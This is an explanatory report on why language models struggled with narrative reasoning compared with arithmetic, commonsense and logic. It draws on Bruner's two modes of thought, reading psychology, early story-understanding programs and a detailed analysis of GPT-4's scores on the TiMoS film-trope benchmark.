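# Why large language models find narrative reasoning harder than arithmetic, commonsense and logic

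## What are narrative reasoning and factual reasoning?

Narrative reasoning means drawing conclusions from a story that depend on how its events, characters and themes fit together, such as why a character lied, how an early scene relates to a later one, or what the story as a whole is about. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Over the past few years, LLMs have become very good at mathematics, everyday commonsense questions and logic. Many studies, a good share of which tested models from 2023 and 2024, found that they were weaker at reasoning about stories. The questions here are how large that gap was, what caused it and how much of it remains.

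Four small problems show the contrast.

| Kind | Question | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 30. How many pencils remain? | Pick out the numbers, multiply, subtract: 84 − 30 = 54. |
| Commonsense | Someone leaves an ice cube on a plate in a warm kitchen overnight. What is on the plate in the morning? | Supply a fact the question omits, that ice melts in the warm, and apply it: water. |
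| Logic | Every key in the drawer is brass. This key is not brass. Does it follow that this key is not in the drawer? | Apply a rule of inference that holds whatever the words mean: yes. |
| Story | A clockmaker and his daughter quarrelled when she left for the city, and they never spoke again. After his funeral she found every clock in the house silent except the one she had mended as a child. She wound it, and let her train go without her. What is the point of the story? | Work out what the details imply about two people, connect them, and say what they add up to. |

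The clockmaker story does not state its point, so the solver has to infer it. This means noticing that the father must have kept winding his daughter's clock while he let the others run down, weighing that against the quarrel, and reading the missed train as a change of heart rather than bad timekeeping. "Love can outlast a quarrel" and "reconciliation can come too late" are both good answers. "Clocks need regular winding" is true in the story but misses its point, and a grader cannot use a calculation to show why.

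This report follows *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models with Trope in Movie Synopses* (Su, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) in using "factual reasoning" for arithmetic, commonsense and logic problems. The paper describes factual reasoning as relying on logical deduction and objective data, and narrative reasoning as requiring a deep understanding of event sequences and extensive knowledge of the world. Its test material was film tropes, which are recurring storytelling devices such as the heroic sacrifice. To recognize a heroic sacrifice, a reader has to understand what the hero died for, not just that the hero died.

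In this usage, factual reasoning covers tasks whose inputs are explicit and whose answers can be checked. Despite the name, it does not mean recalling facts. Commonsense reasoning fits the label poorly, because the ice-cube question depends on knowledge that isn't in the text, and reliance on unstated knowledge is supposed to be one of the marks of a story. Stories are also full of ordinary deduction. Anyone following a detective novel, for example, has to work out who could have been in the library at nine. It seems safest to treat the two labels as names for kinds of task, not for faculties that anyone has located inside a model. The tasks differ by degree in how much of the evidence is in the text and how definitely the answer can be settled.

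### Bruner's two modes of thought

The American psychologist Jerome Bruner made a similar distinction about forty years earlier, in the chapter *Narrative and Paradigmatic Modes of Thought* (1985) and the book *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds* (1986). Bruner held that people have two ways of ordering experience, which complement each other but can't be reduced to one another. The paradigmatic mode, also called logico-scientific, sorts things into categories, relates the categories by operations such as "and", "or" and strict implication, and looks for general causes. It has to be consistent, and its results have to stand up to proof or observation. The narrative mode deals with human or human-like intentions, the actions that follow from them and the trouble they run into, at a particular time and place.

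On Bruner's account, the modes differ mainly in how people judge the results: "arguments convince one of their truth, stories of their lifelikeness". He illustrates this with the word "then". In the proposition "if x, then y", readers look for conditions under which the statement holds universally. In "The king died, and then the queen died", they look for a likely connection between two particular deaths. Bruner lists grief, suicide and foul play as candidates, all of which are plausible, and the sentence doesn't establish which is right.

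Bruner also argued that a story must build two "landscapes" at once. The landscape of action contains the agents, their goals, their situation and the means they use. The landscape of consciousness contains what those agents know, think and feel, or don't. For example, Oedipus shares Jocasta's bed both before and after he learns that she is his mother. His action is the same, but the change in what he knows makes the story a tragedy.

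Bruner's distinction only partly supports the contrast that Su and colleagues draw. Mathematics and logic belong to his paradigmatic mode, but commonsense does not obviously belong there, since much of it concerns what people want and intend, which Bruner placed at the center of narrative. Bruner was also interested mainly in how writers make good stories, whereas most tests of language models ask for an interpretation of an existing story. The claim that the modes are irreducible rests on the different standards by which people judge a proof and a tale, not on an experiment about whether skill at one carries over to the other. It therefore gives no strong reason to predict that a machine good at proofs must be bad at plots. Bruner also granted that a story's world must mostly obey logic, if only so that a writer like Kafka can break the rules to effect.

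Bruner observed in the book that people had spent millennia building aids for paradigmatic thought (logic, mathematics, the sciences, and automata to work in them), but knew "precious little in any formal sense" about how to make good stories. Engineers therefore had a formal target for paradigmatic thought and very little to work from for narrative.

### How researchers test a language model

Su and colleagues tested models with two kinds of prompt, the text given to a model. In the plain prompt, they supplied a film synopsis and asked whether a given trope applied to it. In the longer one, they numbered the synopsis's sentences and asked the model to define the trope, explain why the plot contained it and list the sentences that held the evidence.

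That longer version calls for a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For the pencils, it would be "7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 30 = 54". Writing the steps out helps because the model produces each step from the text before it, which includes the earlier steps. This had a large effect on mathematics. Su and colleagues recount that chain-of-thought prompting took GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, two points past the best purpose-trained system on a set of school mathematics problems.

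Developers later trained models, called reasoning models, to produce long chains of thought before answering, with no special prompt. They did this mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs so that such outputs become more likely. In mathematics, a program can often give the reward automatically by checking the final answer. The GPT-4 and ChatGPT versions that Su and colleagues tested came before this change, and the same caveat applies to every result from 2023 and most from 2024.

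The context window is the amount of text a model can process at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. Most novels fit in that window whole. Earlier models often had to process a long book in pieces or as a summary, which limited which parts of it they could connect.

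A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. SimpleBench, a commonsense benchmark full of trick questions and everyday physical situations, has a typical format. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and every model attempts each question five times. Random guessing would score about 17%.

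Benchmark scores mean little without a comparison, usually a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test under stated conditions. SimpleBench's baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people, who according to Epoch AI answered only some of the questions. With so few people, a model that scores two points above or below the baseline is effectively level with it. A baseline set by literature professors with a free afternoon would also mean something different from one set by hurried online workers, even on the same stories.

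Contamination occurs when a test's texts or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score can overstate how well it reasons. Test makers commonly guard against this by writing new questions and keeping most of them private. Tests based on famous books are especially prone to contamination because the web contains plot summaries, study guides and criticism as well as the books themselves.

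### Precision, recall and F1

Multiple-choice tests usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy is misleading when a model has to find something rare. Suppose a film uses 4 of the 100 tropes on a list. A model that answers "no" to all 100 is 96% accurate, even though it found none of the 4.

Researchers therefore count three quantities. True positives (TP) are the tropes a model correctly names, false positives (FP) are those it names wrongly, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. From these they compute:

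Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. If the model names 6 tropes for that film and 3 of them are among its 4 actual tropes, then TP = 3, FP = 3 and FN = 1. Precision is 3/6 = 0.50, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60. Many papers multiply by 100 and would report this score as 60.

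F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by answering "yes" to everything. Su and colleagues found that a small model, LLaMA-2, did almost exactly that, with a recall of 97.72 and a precision of 8.44. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 53, but the model's F1 was 15.54.

### Mathematics, commonsense and logic in late 2026

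When Su and colleagues wrote, models were good at factual reasoning but had not mastered it. They cited a 2023 finding that GPT-4 scored 5 points below people on CommonsenseQA, a standard commonsense test. That gap has since nearly closed.

In mathematics, the school problems in those early papers stopped distinguishing between leading models long ago. Epoch AI runs a far harder benchmark, FrontierMath, whose top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version and solved the last problem in it that no model had solved. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98%.

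Two months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was discovered "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model, according to a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

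The checking took about a day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem proved was the real Riemann hypothesis. They then ran the proof through several separate checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities certified the result while still looking forward to work that would explain its ideas, so mathematicians could know that the argument was correct before they understood it. Nobody can certify a reading of the clockmaker story that way, and the contrast clearly illustrates Bruner's remarks on verification.

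Models' scores have risen on SimpleBench, a test of commonsense reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, scored 41.7%. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, just short of the human baseline of 83.7%. By late November 2026 the benchmark's team had crossed out the claim on its website that people outperform every tested model. This implies that some model has now passed the human baseline, but that baseline comes from only nine people, so the comparison supports little more than the claim that the best models are level with ordinary adults.

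Logic is harder to isolate, partly because a Lean proof is itself a long logical deduction. The best recent evidence on simple logic comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which put 544 elementary questions to 18 models, covering logical reasoning along with counting, arithmetic, commonsense and the interpretation of images. It uses new questions to avoid contamination, and includes only those that at least one of five strong or fast models had answered wrongly at least once, which made the test harder for models. The top five models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

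The average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. "Solved" on the factual side therefore means right nearly every time, with occasional mistakes on questions a child could answer. Most of these mistakes had little to do with reasoning from text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and all the other skills, including logic, accounted for the remaining 27%.

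## What does a story demand that a sum or a logic problem does not?

The pencil, ice-cube and brass-key problems state nearly everything needed to solve them, while the clockmaker story leaves out most of what matters. Su and colleagues argued that understanding a story means abstracting a theme that no sentence states, connecting events that look unrelated, and using knowledge of people to supply motives that the text omits. They treated abstraction and connection as separate challenges and mentioned motives more briefly, although their main example depends heavily on them.

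That example is the Heroic Sacrifice, a trope in which a character chooses to give up their life or well-being for the greater good or to protect someone. Films usually show it as a death, but the altruism that makes the death a sacrifice can't be seen directly, as a fall from a bridge can. Su and colleagues point out that the concepts and operations in mathematical word problems are explicit. They grant that natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, takes some abstraction, but only within the sentences provided.

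The trope also depends on connections between events. A character's casual remark about loving freedom might explain, much later in the film, what she dies for. Making a careless connection is as bad as missing one. Su and colleagues warn about a plot in which A loves B and then dies in an accident in front of B. This plot contains love and death but not the trope, because A didn't choose to die and didn't save anyone.

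The definition of a heroic sacrifice looks almost like a logic problem. A plot contains one if a character gives up life or well-being by choice and for the sake of others. Anyone who knows whether each condition holds can apply the rule mechanically. It is harder to tell from the plot whether the conditions hold, because "by choice" and "for the sake of others" are facts about a character's mind, and plots mostly show behavior.

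### A worked example

This short story makes all three demands:

1. Anton rowed the ferry from dawn to dusk and charged everyone a coin except the schoolteacher.
2. When a letter came from his son, he put it in his coat and said he would read it at home.
3. That winter the council voted to build a bridge, and the neighbors expected Anton to fight it.
4. Instead he carried the stones across the river for nothing.
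5. On the day the bridge opened, he sold the boat and bought a slate.
6. The teacher found him at the school door with eleven letters in his hand, all of them sealed.

The story never states that Anton can't read, that he is ashamed of it, or that he wants to learn. The remark about reading at home seems like small talk until the sealed letters appear four sentences later. His work on the bridge looks like madness or public spirit until the mention of the slate makes his reason clear. The table lists the main inferences and the evidence for each, with sentence numbers in brackets.

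| Inference | Evidence in the story | What the reader adds | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will end Anton's trade | He lives on fares (1), and the bridge crosses his river (3, 4) | Few people pay for a ferry beside a bridge | Nearly certain |
| Anton can't read | The postponed letter (2), the slate (5), the sealed letters and the school (6) | Parents usually open their children's letters, and pupils learn to write on slates | Strong |
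| He hid this out of shame | "He would read it at home" (2) | Adults often conceal that they can't read | Likely |
| He wanted the bridge so that he could go to school | The long working day (1), the free labor (4), the sale and the slate (5) | Schools open in the daytime | Likely |
| He carried the teacher free because he admired learning | The exception he made (1), in the light of the ending (6) | Favors often express respect | A guess |
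| The story is about what shame costs, or about starting late | All six sentences | A sense of what makes a story worth telling | Open |

Most of these are inferences to the best explanation. A reader could suppose instead that Anton had quarreled with his son and couldn't bear to open the letters, but that would explain the seals and not the slate. New evidence can also overturn a good inference. If a seventh sentence revealed that Anton read well until his eyesight failed, the second row of the table would need rewriting. In deduction, adding premises can't undo a conclusion that already follows. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and almost none of the conclusions a reader draws about Anton have it.

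The story also shows how easily Su and colleagues' warning applies. Anton loves his son and gives up his living, and the village gains a bridge. A reader who only checked for these ingredients would call this a heroic sacrifice. It probably isn't one, since Anton seems to want the lessons for himself, although someone could argue he does it for the son who keeps writing.

### What people do when they read

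Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought of comprehension as building a mental record of the text. In 1983 Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch proposed that readers also build a situation model, which they defined as a representation of "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about (quoted in Gernsbacher, *Activating Knowledge of Fictional Characters' Emotional States*).

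*Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes a 1972 experiment that shows the difference. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Many later believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. When the turtles rested beside the log, people rarely made that mistake, even though the true and false versions again differed only in that word. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so both sentences describe the same scene, which is what people had remembered.

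Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that readers build a model of each clause and add it to a running model of the story so far. Readers link the two along five dimensions: time, space, cause, goals and characters. At sentence 5 of the ferry story, a reader would place the sale after the council's vote, attach it to Anton, and see that the bridge has made the boat useless. The slate fits no goal the reader knows about yet. On this account, readers keep a character's goal easy to recall until it is satisfied, so a long digression need not make them forget it.

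Reading times support much of this. Graesser, Millis and Zwaan (1997), in *Discourse Comprehension*, report that people slow down when an event breaks with the previous one on any of the five dimensions, and that each kind of break has its own effect. Space is the doubtful case, because Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers track it unless asked to.

Readers also connect sentences that are far apart. If a character is described early on as a vegetarian and much later eats a hamburger, readers slow down at the hamburger even when nothing nearby reminds them of her diet, as Graesser and colleagues recount. They do this less when they are unmotivated, have a small working memory, or face an incoherent text. The skill seems to grow out of the simpler one of connecting events within an episode. *The Achievement of Global Coherence through Local Causal Inferences in Narrative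 Comprehension* describes a study of 757 American pupils between third and twelfth grade, in which children understood relations within episodes before relations between them.

Many of the connections between events in a story are causal. *Causal reasoning in the comprehension of simple narrative texts* describes the view of the psychologist Tom Trabasso and his colleagues that comprehension is problem-solving, in which the reader must find a series of causal links from a story's opening to its outcome. Trabasso and his colleagues found that people remember an event better, and judge it more important, the more causal connections it has to the rest of the story. In three experiments, van den Broek and Lorch (1993), in *Network representations of causal relations in memory for narrative texts*, tested how quickly people recognized story events. The results fitted a network of causal links,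 including links between events far apart in the text, rather than a simple chain. In Anton's case, the postponed letter helps to explain the slate, although the bridge episode comes between them.

### Which inferences readers draw

Readers draw only some of the inferences a story allows. Graesser and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences from a fairy tale, in which a dragon is dragging off a girl and a hero comes and fights it. A reader could infer that the hero wanted to rescue the girl, that the girl was frightened, that the hero threw a spear, that he later married her, or that the dragon had scales. To find out which of these inferences readers make, experimenters interrupt them and time how quickly they say a word such as "rescue" or "scales", then compare that with their time for the same word in an unrelated context. A faster response during the story suggests that the reader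 had already made the inference.

Readers reliably infer characters' goals and the causes of events, but they infer far less often how something was done or what will happen next. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, explain this by a "search after meaning", in which readers mainly look for why things happen. *Superordinate Goal Inferences* (1993) reports an effect of goal inferences within 250 milliseconds, though only in people who did well on a comprehension test.

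According to a rival "minimalist" theory, readers draw only the inferences they need to join neighboring sentences, and only when the information is readily available. Graesser and colleagues suspect that the minimalist theory is right when someone skims an unfamiliar text, and the explanatory theory when someone reads at leisure with some background knowledge.

Themes fit this account less well. Graesser and colleagues noted in 1997 that very little research had examined inferences about themes, points and morals, partly because such inferences draw on many parts of a text and don't occur at one identifiable moment. Later work suggests that ordinary readers often don't make them. McCarthy, Magliano and colleagues write in *Constructing Mental Models in Literary Reading* that people with formal literary training interpret as they read, while students mostly paraphrase. When students do interpret,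 they often fall back on cheerful morals such as "never give up", even for stories that end badly. They do better when they are asked afterwards to identify a symbol, for instance, which suggests that they already remember the relevant details.

The three demands do not come equally naturally to people. Readers can infer a character's motive in a quarter of a second, but finding a theme takes effort, training or a prompt. The result of comparing a model with human readers on themes therefore depends a good deal on which readers the researcher recruited and what instructions they were given.

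### Early attempts to formalize themes

Around 1980, computer scientists at Yale tried to represent the point of a story in a form that a program could use. Lehnert (1981), in *Plot Units and Narrative Summarization*, gave each character a sequence of "affect states" of three kinds: + for an event that pleases the character, − for one that displeases them, and M for a neutral mental state, such as a wish. Four types of link join the states:

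- Motivation leads to a mental state.
- Actualization leads from a mental state to an event.
- Termination means that a later state displaces the emotional effect of an earlier one.
- Equivalence joins two views of the same state.

Three possible states at each end and four types of link give 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 possible pairs. Lehnert's rules allow 15, and she named each one, with labels such as "problem", "success", "loss" and "mixed blessing". In one of her examples, John's car won't start (−). This motivates him to want it started (M), his neighbor Paul gets it going (+), and that event terminates the original trouble. The three links are a problem, a success and a resolution, and together they form a larger unit, a problem resolved by intentional means. These units overlap in longer stories, so Lehnert treated them as a graph and used its structure to decide which events belonged in a summary.

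*Recognizing Thematic Units In Narratives* reports some support for the plot-unit scheme. People sorted 36 stories into groups, and plot units generally fitted those groups. But the scheme leaves out a great deal. Lehnert's list includes "sacrifice", which combines a success with a trade-off. This pattern covers only one character, so it cannot represent the person for whom the sacrifice is made, who is central to the trope that Su and colleagues discuss.

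Michael Dyer, also at Yale, worked on abstract themes more directly. *The Role of TAUs in Narratives* (Dyer, 1981) introduced Thematic Affect Units, which he later renamed Thematic Abstraction Units. Each one describes a kind of planning failure, including the plan, its intended effect, why it failed, and how to avoid or recover from the failure. Many correspond to proverbs. In one of Dyer's stories, a minister giving an interview to *Penthouse* condemns President Carter for giving one to *Playboy*. In another, Iran, while holding 52 American hostages, protests that the seizure of its London embassy breaks international law. The stories share almost no content, but both fit the unit Dyer called TAU-HYPOCRISY, in which someone appeals to a higher authority against conduct much like their own, and the appeal fails for that reason.

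Dyer observed that a program that could answer how many hostages there were and who had seized the London embassy would still fail to identify why anyone would tell the story. Early experiments by Colleen Seifert suggested that people notice patterns of planning failure in stories. Readers could write new stories with the same failure in a different setting, and other people tended to sort these stories by the type of failure, even when some shared a subject.

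This work shows that at least some themes have a structure definite enough to write down, but it did much less to help find that structure in ordinary prose. Someone drawing Lehnert's map of Anton first has to enter "wants to read his son's letters" as a mental state, and that is the inference a reader finds hard. Word meanings were also a problem. *A computational model for plot units* presents AESOP, a later program that produces plot units automatically, and reports that existing dictionaries did not list which verbs are good or bad for the thing acted on, as "eat" is bad for whatever gets eaten.

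### Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Bruner called a good story and a well-formed argument "different natural kinds". McCarthy and colleagues draw a related distinction between logical inferences, whose correctness depends on rules that hold in any context, and inferences about a story, whose correctness depends on some world, real or imagined. The distinction is real, but commonsense inferences depend on a world just as inferences about stories do.

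Many tests of supposedly factual reasoning also contain stories. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) used an automatic classifier to estimate how common they are. They found stories in about one in four items of HellaSwag, a commonsense test that asks what is likely to happen next in a short scene. The figure was about one in seven for BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and one in three for MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Models' reputation for factual reasoning therefore rests partly on small pieces of narrative. These figures don't show that the tests measured an understanding of themes, however, because a question can contain a story without requiring anyone to interpret it.

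Story form alone does not make a problem hard, since logic problems can also be told as stories. In one old puzzle, a ferryman must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The puzzle has a hero, a goal and a threat, but it can be solved in seven crossings without knowing why the man wants the cabbage. Stories can also be translated into logic. *Story Understanding... Calculemus!* (Michael, 2013) argues that a form of logic can represent stories and answer questions about them.

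Research mathematics is the most difficult case for Su and colleagues' account. It relies on many abstractions that problem statements don't mention, and it connects distant ideas in ways at least as surprising as any in fiction. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it using a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, neither of which the equation mentions. Models now contribute to research mathematics, which they could not do if they were simply unable to abstract or connect distant ideas. Su and colleagues compared stories mainly with school-level problems, which made abstraction and connection look more distinctive of stories than they are.

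So most of the difference appears to be one of degree. The closest thing to a difference in kind is how people settle whether an answer is right. A mathematician who suspects a connection between two fields can try to prove it, and a wrong guess eventually fails. A reader who suspects that Anton's free rides for the teacher are connected to his unread letters can only say how well the idea fits the story, and another careful reader may disagree.

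### Three factors that the contrast bundles together

Comparing a novel's theme with a sum changes several things at once, and any of them might cause a model to do worse.

One factor is missing premises. The pencil problem and the ferry story both leave their answers unstated, but the pencil problem supplies every number needed to calculate 54, whereas the ferry story omits premises such as how people behave when they are ashamed.

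Unlike a sum or a logic problem, a story can raise questions that have no agreed answer to check against. Hamilton and colleagues sort questions about stories by how much the answers may reasonably vary. "Deterministic" questions, such as a character's name, have one right answer. "Consensus" questions have answers that cluster around a common view. "Perspectival" questions, such as the moral of a story, have a range of acceptable answers that depends on context.

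The remaining factor is length, which matters mostly when the evidence is spread across the text, because finding one sentence in a long book is a different task from weighing a hundred sentences together. Hamilton and colleagues separate "local" questions, which concern one point in a story, from "global" ones, which require abstracting from a whole story or a large part of it.

These factors can occur separately, as the following questions show.

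| Question | Missing premises? | No agreed check? | Long text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pencils remain? | No | No | No |
| What is on the plate in the morning? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the point of Anton's story? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What color is the front door in chapter 2 of a long novel? | No | No | Yes |
| Who is the murderer, before the detective explains? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is a long novel about? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

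Hamilton and colleagues separate whether a narrative feature is global or local from whether it is deterministic or perspectival. They treat a story's point of view as global but deterministic, while a character's motive can be local but perspectival.

Each factor would produce a different pattern of failure. If missing premises were the main obstacle, models should also do badly at commonsense, where by late 2026 the best were about level with ordinary adults. If length were the obstacle, they should struggle with long contracts as well as long novels, and find Anton easy. If the lack of an agreed check were the obstacle, they should struggle even with six-sentence stories, and some of the difficulty might come from how they are scored or trained rather than how they read. Length is unlikely to explain much of what Su and colleagues found, because half of their film synopses had 921 words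 or fewer.

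## How well do models recognise tropes in film plots?

The best-known evidence that language models struggle with stories comes from a test of film tropes called Tropes in Movie Synopses, or TiMoS. *Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films* (Chang, Su and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test, which uses 5,623 plot synopses from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia. The answer key came from TVTropes, a wiki whose volunteers list the tropes they notice in films and other works. The team started with the 144 most common tropes and kept 95 that a reader might detect from a written plot. They dropped Soundtrack Dissonance, for example, because it depends on the music.

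Some of the 95 tropes describe a character or an object, such as Cool Car. Others describe what characters do to each other, such as Pet the Dog, in which a villain has a moment of kindness, or how the plot works, such as Red Herring. A reader can spot a cool car in one sentence, but a heroic sacrifice is harder to recognise. In one synopsis, Batman flies away from a city and a mushroom cloud follows, and the reader has to infer that he left to save the city's people.

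In the test, a model reads a synopsis and decides which of the 95 tropes it contains. Chang and colleagues trained several systems on 4,059 labeled synopses and tested them on 849 others (825 according to Su and colleagues, who reused the test set). Their own MulCom, which combined information about words, sentences and relations between characters, scored highest of the systems, with an F1 of 25.00. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored 23.97, and people scored 64.87.

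### The human score and the answer key

Chang and colleagues gave people an easier version of the test, with 40 synopses and ten candidate tropes for each instead of 95. People could answer "match" if the synopsis gave clear evidence of the trope, "similar" if the trope was conceivable from context and common sense, or "none". The usual figure for human performance, 64.87, counts both "match" and "similar" as a yes, so it includes a good deal of educated guessing. Counting only "match", people scored 49.77, which is still clearly better than MulCom's 27.48 on the same sample.

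The guessing helped because TVTropes volunteers mostly label the film, not the synopsis. Chang and colleagues give the example of a knife fight, which might well include a beheading that the synopsis leaves out. Loosening the standard for saying yes raised precision from 56.25 to 65.77, when it would normally lower it. This suggests that good guesses about what was on screen tend to match the answer key.

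The answer key probably has gaps too, because volunteers list only the tropes they notice and a film can contain hundreds. A correct answer that nobody has listed counts as a false positive. This lowers precision for models and people alike, so even an ideal reader would score well below 100. Contamination could raise scores, since TVTropes is public and a model may have seen a film's list of tropes in training. Neither study measured the size of these effects.

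### GPT-4's scores

Su and colleagues gave the test to GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Meta's LLaMA-2, all models from 2023. In one format, the model received a synopsis and the whole list of tropes and had to pick all that applied. In the other, which they called trope-wise querying, it answered yes or no about one trope at a time, so each film took 95 questions.

| Format | Model | Chain of thought | Precision | Recall | F1 |
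|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tropes at once | ChatGPT | Yes | 24.60 | 9.01 | 13.19 |
| All tropes at once | GPT-4 | Yes | 22.80 | 15.33 | 15.33 |
| All tropes at once | LLaMA-2, fine-tuned | No | 19.66 | 14.03 | 16.37 |
| One trope at a time | LLaMA-2 | No | 8.44 | 97.72 | 15.54 |
| One trope at a time | ChatGPT | No | 17.96 | 19.93 | 18.89 |
| One trope at a time | ChatGPT | Yes | 11.80 | 71.24 | 20.25 |
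| One trope at a time | GPT-4 | No | 19.50 | 44.38 | 27.10 |

GPT-4's score rose from 15.33 to 27.1, slightly above MulCom, which had the advantage of training on thousands of labeled examples. Su and colleagues attribute the 11.8-point gain to trope-wise querying and conclude that the models could not handle many concepts at once. But GPT-4 used chain of thought in only one of the two results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The ChatGPT comparison is cleaner because the model used chain of thought in both formats. ChatGPT gained 7 points, and its precision fell by half.

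The models' poor performance doesn't seem to have come from not knowing the tropes. They could define the tropes when asked, and adding definitions to the all-at-once prompt lowered ChatGPT's score from 13.19 to 9.93. Synopsis length doesn't seem to explain it either, since Su and colleagues found no significant correlation between length and ChatGPT's accuracy.

GPT-4's first row contains an error. In every other row, precision and recall give the published F1. In this one, a precision of 22.80 and a recall of 15.33 should give

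2 × 22.80 × 15.33 / (22.80 + 15.33) = 18.33

The F1 of 15.33 may be right, in which case the recall was about 11.5. Or the recall may be right and the F1 should be 18.33, which differs from the published figure by one digit. The gain to 27.1 would then be 8.8 points instead of 11.8.

For the older systems, MulCom and BERT, Su and colleagues list mean average precision in the precision column. This measure averages precision over many possible cut-offs for counting a trope as present, so MulCom's 18.73 can't be compared with GPT-4's 19.5, although their F1 scores can be.

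### What an F1 of 15 means

Su and colleagues describe the models' first scores as no better than random guessing. The arithmetic shows why. Each trope appears in about 8% of the synopses on average. A program that always answers "yes" finds every true case, so its recall is 1, and 8% of its answers are right, so its precision is 0.08:

F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 1 / (0.08 + 1) = 0.148

A program that answers yes for every trope would have an F1 score of 14.8 out of 100, about the same as GPT-4's 15.33. LLaMA-2, which answered yes for nearly every trope, scored slightly higher than GPT-4. A program that tosses a coin for each trope would have a recall of 50% and an F1 of 13.8, close to the published random baseline of 13.97.

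(The 8% is not quite secure. Chang and colleagues also report an average of 12 tropes per synopsis, which would be nearly 13% of 95. But when LLaMA-2 said yes almost every time, it was right 8.44% of the time, which supports the lower figure.)

GPT-4 had the same F1 as LLaMA-2, but it was selective, while LLaMA-2 picked tropes indiscriminately. GPT-4's precision was 22.80, nearly three times what random picks would achieve. If its true recall was 11.5, it named about four tropes per film, roughly one of which was on the TVTropes list. Picking four tropes per film at random would give a precision of 8, a recall of about 4 and an F1 between 5 and 6. So GPT-4 did much better than chance but missed most of the tropes on the list.

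When GPT-4 was asked about one trope at a time, the same calculation suggests it said yes to about 17 tropes per film, of which three or four were actually listed for that film. Its recall rose a great deal, while its precision hardly changed. The improvement probably came from the model no longer stopping too early on a long list of tropes, more than from a better understanding of plots.

### Chain of thought on the trope test

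To save money, Su and colleagues compared prompts on a subset of 100 synopses and 20 tropes, always asking about one trope at a time.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Plain | 22.57 | 18.90 | 20.57 |
| ChatGPT | Chain of thought, with a worked example | 15.09 | 72.67 | 24.99 |
| ChatGPT | "Think step by step" | 19.52 | 52.65 | 28.48 |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 20.86 | 50.87 | 29.59 |
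| GPT-4 | Chain of thought, with a worked example | 19.19 | 51.16 | 27.91 |

Chain of thought raised ChatGPT's score from 20.57 to 24.99 but lowered GPT-4's from 29.59 to 27.91. Su and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already have been reasoning in steps without writing them down. But the 1.7-point drop is weak evidence that chain of thought did any harm, because the subset contained only about 160 true cases if its 20 tropes were about as common as the rest.

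The effect on ChatGPT is much larger, but it may be partly due to the wording of the prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt included a worked example. In one version, a newsboy drifts out to sea in a rowboat, and the sample answer explains why this is a Downer Ending and finishes with "yes". Su and colleagues tried a second example, about a detective who accidentally kills a suspect, and got similar results. But the answer in that example was also "yes", so they could not tell from the comparison whether the examples were teaching the model to agree. ChatGPT's recall of 72.67 is what one would expect if they were. When the researchers replaced the example with an instruction to "think step by step", ChatGPT answered yes less often and scored 28.48, almost level with GPT-4's best.

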